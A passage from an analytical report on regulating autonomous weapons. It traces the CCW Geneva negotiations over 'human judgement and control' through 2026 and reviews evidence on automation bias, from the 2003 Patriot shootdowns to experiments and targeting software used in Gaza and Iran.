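4. Autonomous weapons can spare more civilians than other weapons, so new restrictions could cost lives.
5. Fixed standards would handicap responsible armed forces against enemies who face no such constraints.

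States in the talks accept that IHL applies, but they disagree about what it requires. The United States and six allies have proposed "Draft Articles" that would spell this out. Under these articles, a combatant may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Due diligence may depend on how well the weapon should perform, what alternatives she had and how urgent the situation was. In the eight-hour search of 200 square kilometres, a commander who urgently needed to find a launcher and had good test results might satisfy this standard. She would fail the ICRC's standard because she could not assess every resulting strike. The ICRC also bases its standard on existing IHL, so the two readings of the same law can give opposite answers on whether she may launch.

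The premise about duties is sound, but a duty to assess an attack helps civilians only if somebody knows enough to carry it out. The United States accepts that relying on a weapon to select targets makes it "fundamentally different from other weapons". It argues that states should clarify how the existing rules apply before they decide whether they need new ones. After more than a decade of talks, states still disagree on how the existing rules apply. Some also want new rules to close gaps in accountability, as the chair of the Geneva talks told Reuters (Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

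The third premise is the familiar American objection to the term "human control". American diplomats restated it in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, again in 2025. In March 2026 they proposed replacing the term with "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). But IHL regulates how people conduct an attack as well as its outcome. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful. A commander who shelled a town without looking at a map would break the law even if the shells hit only a tank and harmed no civilians. IHL therefore requires human assessment, but this does not imply that a person must control the weapon after launch.

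The argument about enemies has some force. Le Poidevin notes that European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over Russian threats. But the argument shows only that new limits bring a military disadvantage, not that existing law is adequate. Forces that obey IHL are also at a disadvantage against an enemy who ignores it, and the United States does not conclude that its forces should stop obeying it.

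### A machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers

The premise that autonomous weapons can spare civilians is the hardest for critics to answer, because if it is true, requiring human approval could kill people. According to the United States, AI can combine data from several sensors to identify a target and choose a precise aim point. Autonomous weapons can also give commanders more time to gather information before they strike. The United States concludes that IHL "may be understood to encourage" such weapons where they put fewer civilians at risk, and warns that restrictions would favour older, "dumb" weapons.

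But a lower error rate does not guarantee less harm. Suppose soldiers checking vehicles wrongly attack 10 in every 1,000, while a machine wrongly attacks 2. If the machine is so cheap that commanders use it to check 10,000 vehicles instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 10 to 20. The extra checks might be militarily worthwhile, but commanders could not justify them by the error rate alone.

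If a person and a machine together would do better than either alone, an autonomous weapon should be compared with that combination, not with soldiers acting alone. The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may require a commander to choose a weapon that allows human intervention, if using it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, a machine should be allowed to act alone against incoming missiles if it performs better against them than soldiers or any practical combination of soldier and machine.

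The United States considers a technology likely to be more ethical if it protects civilians better. Better protection for civilians does not address the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill a person, because that objection also applies to soldiers the machine correctly identifies. IHL does not prohibit letting a machine make that decision, so a ban would require a new rule like the one the ICRC proposes.

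### Whether outsiders could check the limits

A numerical limit is easier to apply than a standard of judgement. If a treaty allowed a munition to search for 30 minutes and it struck after four hours, investigators could show a breach without knowing what the commander thought. Some of the evidence, such as radar tracks or videos of the launch and strike, might come from outside the force that launched the munition. If the treaty allowed attacks only on tanks, repeated attacks on people in open fields would also be hard to explain as attacks on tanks.

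Investigators would still have to show that the weapon had been acting autonomously. A drone strike on a soldier leaves the same physical damage whether the drone or its operator selected him. A government accused of breaking the ban on autonomously targeting people could claim that an operator chose every target, and it would usually hold the recordings that could disprove this.

Inspections before use face a similar problem. A file may determine whether a camera-guided drone attacks missile launchers or infantry, and a number in the mission plan may set its time limit. A technician could change both overnight without any outwardly visible sign, then change them back before the next inspection. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again when a change affects how it selects or engages targets, and the United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020) recommends reviewing modified weapons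 as good practice. But the state that owns the weapon conducts these reviews itself. The Lieber Institute article compares verifying compliance to "tilting at windmills", because China and other major powers disclose so little about their weapons and reviews.

Automatic logs would help, and the United States recommends them for investigating how a weapon performed and how people used it. Inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Somebody would have to test the software first, because a fingerprint can't show what the software does. After a strike, inspectors would need access to the weapon to confirm that it had been running the approved version. Few armed forces would give foreigners that access to a weapon they were using in a war.

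Limits built into hardware are easier to inspect than limits set in software. A seeker that detects only radar signals cannot start targeting people after an update, and a small fuel tank limits how long the weapon can operate and the area it can cover. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions already uses such a limit. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. An inspector can open a shell and count the submunitions. Physical limits would restrict a long-range drone with a camera less. Such a drone could carry out many missions, which makes it useful to armed forces.

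Earlier bans had an advantage because the prohibited object was usually recognisable. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans mines designed to be triggered by a person, while anti-vehicle mines remain lawful. States can count the banned mines, destroy their stocks and clear the ground, and a mine found later is evidence that somebody laid it. States had first tried to regulate mines with fences, monitoring and limits on how long they could remain active, but most governments decided that this did not protect civilians well enough.

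The blinding-laser protocol is a closer precedent because it defines the banned weapon partly by its purpose. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC counts it among the most successful weapons bans because states agreed on it before any army had fielded such lasers, so none had to give them up. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could have the same advantage if states adopted it early enough. But it would be harder to verify than the mine ban, because a government could delete the targeting software in front of inspectors and restore it from a backup after they left.

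## Context-appropriate human judgement and control in the Geneva talks

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government could block either the ICRC's proposed bans or a declaration that existing law is enough. From 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) tried a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and allows the requirements to vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

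### Joining the two words

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and would have banned weapons that operated without it. By December 2025, the draft put "judgement" before "control" and no longer included the ban.

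The combined phrase gave the United States "judgement" and the adjective "context-appropriate", which is close to its own term "appropriate" and does not specify a level of judgement or control. Campaigners and their allied governments got "control", with "human" applied to both nouns, and a list of practical measures under the phrase.

In 2025, Reaching Critical Will reports, American diplomats still objected to joining "in a single package" the words "context-appropriate human judgement and control." They argued that states already disagreed about what "human control" meant and that a combined standard would leave more room for interpretation. They wanted the GGE to spell out existing law and the measures that help armed forces follow it. The objection was surprising because their government had chosen "appropriate" for its flexibility, but later debates supported their concern.

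A 2025 background paper by the chair covered "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons, usually understood as selecting and engaging targets (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". It based this warning on the history of cluster munitions. Their defenders used to say that armies could safely fire them at tanks in a desert, but states that had them later used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

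"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" includes no rule for how much control each setting requires, so it matters whether a state starts its reasoning with the setting or with the control available. With such a rule, the same combinations of weapon and setting would pass either way. An air force that starts with the setting may decide that an empty stretch of sea needs little control, and buy a radar munition that nobody can recall. If the war then moves to a crowded coast, it will be tempted to use the munition there because it has nothing else. If it started with the control available, it would have to leave the munition in storage.

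### The December 2025 text

The 18 December *Rolling text* (2025) from the CCW's GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) sets out the compromise standard in detail. How much it requires depends on the verbs it uses. States had agreed to the wording only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was settled until everything was.

| Subject | Operative words | What follows |
|---|---|---|
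| The standard itself | "is needed" | Context-appropriate human judgement and control, to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law |
| Five measures, A to E | "should ensure" | States apply the standard through these measures, among others |
| Design, development and use | "must be taken into account" | All the prohibitions, requirements and measures |
| Accountability | "must ensure" | Individuals answer for the use of the weapon, including through a responsible chain of human command |

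"Is needed" does not specify who has to meet the need. The measures are recommendations, and "must" applies only to states' duty to take them into account. A government that considered fitting an off switch and decided against it could argue that it had met this duty, although it had not followed the recommendation.

Measure A places the weapon under "a responsible chain of command and control". It requires a human to assess the legal obligations, especially as they apply to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and it requires the chain of command to give due regard to ethics. It does not require anyone to look at each target. It also does not specify the rank of the person who makes the legal assessment, so a lawyer at headquarters might make it for an officer who launches the weapon.

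Measure B requires that the weapon's effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". The suggested means are limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. Because the required control is over effects, a commander could achieve it by choosing a small search area and then leaving the munition alone.

Under Measure C, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, whether through machine learning during the mission or in some other way. Adding mobile launchers to the munition's list of targets would surely be a significant change. Searching for five minutes longer than planned might not be, and the text gives no test for cases in between.

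Measure D calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition with no radio link can comply by self-destructing when its time limit expires, even if its commander learned hours earlier that it should be recalled.

Measure E keeps the weapon inside "a defined perimeter" and restricts it to "military objects". Taken literally, "objects" excludes soldiers, but a recommendation in a list of measures is much weaker than the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people.

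Together, the measures still allow broad uses of autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a whole province for a week. She has carried out a legal assessment, set the provincial border as the perimeter, restricted the munition to military radars and set it to destroy itself on the seventh day, and its software cannot alter its orders. She has followed A, C, D and E. Only B might rule this out, since she would struggle to anticipate a week of strikes, but B requires only that she anticipate them "adequately". A separate, firmer provision prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances.

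### Turning the phrase round

The December text did not require weapons to be reliable, predictable or traceable. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that participants in an online consultation in January noticed this gap, and that some wanted a ban on systems that do not allow human control. The chair's version of 5 June included all three requirements. On 1 September, in the last week of talks, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger version. It also asked them to keep "human" linked to both "judgment" and "control", because the chair was now proposing "control and human judgment".

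In the new order, "human" modified only "judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records why the change mattered to delegations. Israel welcomed it, saying the old phrase encouraged people to think that continuing human control was required while the weapon operates. Britain argued that direct human control is only one of the technical and organisational means by which armed forces control weapons. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" could suggest that a machine might control itself. Norway regarded even "human judgment and control" as a major concession and was sceptical of going further, but said it could accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance.

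The substance was in the next sentence of the chair's proposal. People could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use of the weapon would comply with IHL. Several governments disliked the proviso for opposite reasons:

- Israel thought it might require a human determination for each use. It proposed to say only that the use must comply with IHL, which would test the result and not the decision.
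- Norway read it as implying that a determination before activation is always enough. The duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, it said, can require people to reassess when circumstances change.
- Pakistan feared that a good-faith determination would replace control, whatever the commander could or could not do afterwards. Care is a standard of conduct, its delegate said, while capacity is an ability to act.

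Ireland and Norway wanted people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgements while the weapon operates. Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that its wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon when the law requires one. For example, a ship's crew that switches on a missile defence for 20 seconds may not need to make a new legal judgement in that time, in which case the requirement would add nothing, but a commander whose munition circles for six hours may well need to make one.

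The ICRC took a middle position on control. It agreed with several states that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but said that people have to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. It also wanted the measures to be compulsory. It said they were already general enough to suit every state, because they set no maximum area or duration, and would be meaningless if they were optional. Canada and Israel did not regard the measures as a list of obligations, and Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate".

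The chair introduced the measures with a line that made them neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever." Pakistan would have preferred an obligation but accepted the wording: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

### What the group adopted in September

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day after the chair proposed that delegates "stop the clock". The compromise phrase changed. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the United States, Brazil and others call the adopted standard "control and human judgment". Italy added that people exercise it directly or indirectly.

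Delegations at that meeting also listed what had been lost. Several of the losses were provisions that the December text had contained:

| Subject | December 2025 text | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Specific prohibition dropped |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Provision dropped |
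| A system changing its own mission parameters | Not significantly without a human | Measure dropped |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Reference dropped |
| Legal review after a modification | Recommended | Recommendation dropped |
| Reliability, predictability, traceability | Absent | Absent |

Brazil told the meeting that every earlier version of the rolling text had included reliability, predictability and traceability. The December version contains none of them. The June draft included all three, but the report omits them.

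The cuts came late. On 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said he had removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about human-authorised mission parameters. A week later, Norway listed human authorisation of changes to those parameters among the measures missing from the final text, so the group probably removed it in the last few hours. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

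The report did gain a definition, which states had failed to agree on for a decade. The December draft already had a provisional version. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, the chair stated before the adoption how the group understood the new wording. On that understanding, a system is judged by what it "is capable of", whatever its designers intended it for. A formation is a "specific group of targets" if the people planning the attack have themselves identified it, but a class of targets within which the system determines which objects to engage is not. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction, which separates a missile fired at a known frigate from a munition sent to look for one.

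Turkey then said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement did "not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" or require constant direct control. It read "must" in the text as restating duties that each state already had under the treaties it had joined. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also held that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Two days later, an AFP report carried by The Express Tribune as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

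The other statements differed almost as widely. The chair presented control and human judgement as a requirement. The United States praised the paragraphs on the subject as a critical advance in collective thinking. Russia said that human control was important for compliance with IHL and that each state should choose its form and methods. Mexico regretted the lack of a clearer definition, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying the standard. The ICRC welcomed the principle but called the report a "missed opportunity" because it restated general rules of IHL without turning them into instructions for the people who build and use the weapons.

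### The Review Conference of November 2026

The September report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus what the GGE should do next. Support for a treaty was broad. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. During the conference it announced a figure of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts measure different things, as JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

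The strongest support for a binding instrument came from three Latin American states (Brazil, Mexico and Panama), three European ones (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) and New Zealand, all of which wanted the talks finished within a year. Norway and Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but were willing to combine it with political commitments or guidelines. At the preparatory meeting, Ireland and several others had ruled out another round of discussion. The ICRC's delegate told the same meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

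France would have accepted a negotiating mandate but was prepared to settle for something everyone could support. Singapore considered a binding treaty premature because a treaty without the states that have the most capable weapons would hardly be effective. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China said it supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but did not commit to a treaty.

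The main resistance came from Russia, which raised procedural objections, and the United States, which favoured voluntary norms. In September the United States had also asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and specialised subgroups, arguing that much legal and technical work remained. Supporters of a treaty could agree that this work was needed, and Norway suggested doing it during the negotiations, as states had done in their talks on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

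The talks on a treaty mandate collapsed early on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The conference instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. JURIST reports that the group will draft the provisions first and then recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

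### Agreement and postponement

Defenders of loose wording can point to progress. States had no common definition of an autonomous weapon in 2024 but had one two years later. Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC, all of which favour strong rules, said openly that control need not be constant or direct. The United States accepted a text with "control" in it after resisting the word for years. An early demand for an exact standard might have ended the talks before any of this happened. This part of the record fits Crootof's argument that states often agree on a principle before they agree on its content.

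The disputes that would decide an actual case are still open. Suppose a commander launches a munition after determining in good faith that its six-hour search will be lawful. Three hours later she learns that refugees are moving into the area, but she cannot recall the munition. In Israel's view, measures taken before launch can supply the necessary control and judgement, so the lack of a recall link need not count against her. In Norway and Pakistan's view, she should have kept the ability to act on a new judgement. Both sides joined a consensus on "control and human judgment", so a prosecutor or a foreign ministry could quote the phrase against her or in her defence.

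A vague general phrase does little harm if the text also contains precise measures, because an official who cannot say what "context-appropriate" means can still check whether a weapon can change its own targets. In September the group kept a general phrase but dropped that measure, along with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. This made the text easier to accept but much harder to apply. In 2025 the United States had advised spending less effort on the label and more on specific legal requirements and measures. That advice would have been sound if states had then agreed on the measures.

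The November mandate also relies on an ambiguous word, "instrument", which can mean a treaty to Austria and voluntary guidelines to the United States. Postponing the disagreement may be useful if the next two years settle who must make the legal determination, how long it remains valid and which measures are compulsory. But under the consensus rule, governments that prefer the present position have little reason to settle these questions. States that want a precise treaty could negotiate one among themselves, as they did on anti-personnel mines. However, South Africa and India have warned against moving the subject out of the CCW, and Russia and the United States would probably not take part.

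## Evidence on how people judge machine-selected targets

Somebody will have to judge the targets that machines select, whatever instrument the GGE drafts by 2028. A May 2025 version of the Geneva text asked states to mitigate automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although their Aegis system had identified it correctly. The evidence on both errors comes from a few investigated accidents, experiments on volunteers, and disputed accounts of the wars in Gaza and Iran.

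### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise a launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably hit every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

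The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

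The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot software's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The crew could have prevented the shootdown by waiting, because the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to fire early and trust the system, and had drilled them more on generic threats than on false alarms.

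Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of how crews had used the system. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the standby safeguard failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and the officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit a US Navy F-18.

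An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer had authority over the launch but either did not know or did not remember what the order would do, a combination the tracing condition is meant to exclude.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that a largely automatic system with trusting operators would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Patriot's two mistaken launches amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were two of its 11 engagements. Similarly, most of the seeker's flags on the busy road were wrong. A crew that judges the system by its overall record will therefore trust it too much at the moment of launch.

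The Army had also let its crews' skills decline. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". According to Hawley, the Army was so confident in the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War that it reduced crews' training and experience. He had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

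Hawley's account also illustrates the risk of vague standards. For roughly 20 years, American air defences had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. He writes that officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### From operator to supervisor

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down aircraft by mistake. They found that as designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Operators in this role can have too little to do to stay alert, and then suddenly have too much. An American general described the Patriot crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators also have to second-guess decisions they no longer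 make and may not understand.

Bode and Watts conclude that, besides being able to abort an attack, operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. An Iranian crew did not know enough about the situation in January 2020, when its Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Iranian commanders had warned of incoming cruise missiles. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and could not reach their superiors for authorisation.

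Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, a human misidentified the airliner, and a rule requiring human approval would not have saved it. The case supports their point about knowledge of the situation better than their criticism of automation.

They also argue that decades of such practice have created an unspoken norm that a small human role is acceptable. They show clearly that the role has shrunk in the systems they examined. But they chose their four cases because each ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often supervisors catch a machine's mistakes or how many lives automatic defences have saved.

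### What the experiments measured

Experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine, but so far most participants have never chosen a real target. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

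People who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an AI. The chance was 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences between the groups are modest. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance by less than two percentage points.

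In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about two-fifths less often. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing 8.5% of answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. The comparison group changed nearly the same share for both, 11.7% for the well-tested adviser and 11.4% for the other.

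*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

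| Participants | Number | Correct without advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public in nine countries | 9,000 | 53% (practice rounds) | 23% of rounds with advice |
| Public comparable to the cadets | 702 | 52% (practice rounds) | 23% of rounds with advice |
| West Point cadets | 236 | 77% (practice rounds) | 14% of rounds with advice |
| Holbrook, first experiment | 135 | 72% | 58% of rounds in which the robot disagreed |
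| Holbrook, second experiment | 423 | 65% | 67% of rounds in which the robot disagreed |

The aircraft figures come from the summary statistics. Kahn and colleagues report lower rates in their main comparison, 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets, but the gap between the groups is similar. The results of the two kinds of experiment are also more similar than they appear. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, and they seldom change an answer that the adviser supports, so a rate of 23% across all rounds suggests that the public changed their answers in nearly half the rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

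It was reasonable for the public to consider changing their answers when an adviser described as well tested disagreed, because they were right only 53% of the time in the practice rounds, barely better than chance. The cadets were much better at the task, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice changed their answers less. The cadets may therefore have kept their answers because they recognised the aircraft, not because of what West Point had taught them about AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Also, the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used AI chatbots.

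Holbrook and colleagues give clearer evidence of harm. When the robot disagreed with participants, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41%, worse than guessing, in the second. An adviser who contradicts people at random is wrong whenever they were right, so people who are usually right become less accurate if they defer to it. But these participants had little to rely on except a fading memory, and their average confidence in their first answers was about 55%. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to reproduce military targeting.

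Professionals doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts performed realistic tasks. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answer. However, the Patriot crews were trained soldiers doing their own jobs, which is a reason to be cautious about this finding. Expertise helps only if people also have the information they need to disagree with the machine and an organisation that lets them do so.

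More accurate software can make human review less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose 10% of a system's proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, so 5% of proposals are mistakes that get through. If engineers reduce the error rate to 2% but reviewers become less careful and catch only a tenth of the mistakes, 1.8% get through. Fewer civilians would die, but human approval would add almost no protection, because reviewers would catch mistakes in only 0.2% of proposals.

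### Target review in Gaza and Iran

The best-known claim about wartime practice concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the military relied heavily on AI-generated lists of people. Reviewers reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve a recommendation and, according to the officers, mainly checked that the target was a man. Lavender had reportedly marked about 37,000 people, with an error rate of about 10%.

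According to The Cove, the Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", rejected the figures as baseless, and maintained that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Reviewers could have routinely approved targets in 20 seconds despite that rule, so the statement does not establish what they did. Neither side has published records that would let outsiders time the reviews or count the mistakes.

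Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing a later press investigation, they hold that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. On that account, the most important human judgement was deciding how certain the system had to be before a person became a target. That decision would affect everyone on the list, and a careful reviewer later in the process might never know who made it.

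Less is public about the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues, relying on Katrina Manson's reporting, write that US Central Command used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that such software helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an Army corps using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

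Like Maven's daily capacity, these figures do not show how long anyone spent judging a target. If Maven mainly saves time on collecting and passing on information, commanders could use that time to think or to strike more targets. Admiral Cooper's promise does not settle which, and no public account gives review times for individual strikes.

### Remedies and their measured effects

After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. In later tests of Patriot software, he reports, crews had similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script. He wants longer training built around difficult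 cases. Hawley gives no figures for how much the existing changes helped, and the cadet study did not measure the effect of training, though its results are consistent with a benefit.

Slower approval has a mixed record. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but the second look before the F-18 shootdown failed because an officer misunderstood how to use it. The Air Force then took over authority for every Patriot launch, and no further shootdowns followed in that war. This is weak evidence for slower approval, because no more ballistic missiles came and the Patriots did not fire again. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such permission to be practical, so delay is better suited to planned strikes.

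The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, with new displays and software to support it. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best designs make users check the evidence independently, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own may not be enough, because many participants in the aircraft and robot experiments still deferred to the machine under that procedure. A reviewer probably also needs something to check the machine against, such as a recent image or a second intelligence source.

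None of these experiments varied the number of targets per reviewer, so they did not test whether a lighter workload improves judgment. At the reported Gaza figures of 37,000 names and 20 seconds per name, review takes about 206 hours of work. At 20 minutes per name, it would take about 12,300 hours, which 30 analysts working ten-hour days could finish in six weeks. An army could therefore conduct longer reviews if it wanted to, at least for targets that can wait. A lighter workload would not help Patriot crews, who had too little to do for most of their shift.

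*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends combining training, design and organisational procedures, based on case studies of cars, airliners and air defence. Two of The Cove's proposed unit procedures are more specific. In one, the operator reads out the software's confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising a strike. In the other, a legal officer asks five set questions. The lawyer in The Cove's 90-second scenario would have six seconds for each question. The Cove reports no trials of either procedure.

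Certification would rely less on the operator, but it works only if somebody acts on the test results. Many exercises had shown that the Patriot's identification equipment performed badly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Armed forces could test human review directly by adding known false targets to exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. Repeating the exercises with longer reviews, different displays or fewer targets per person would show which change helps reviewers catch more mistakes.

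## Scope and enforceability compared on three weapons

Exercises with false targets can show how well people review a machine's choices, but not how much review a weapon should have. The standards disagree about that, most visibly when they are all applied to the same weapons. The three cases below are hypothetical, and their details matter because moving a weapon a few kilometres can change whether it meets a standard.

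### A gun, a munition and a list of names

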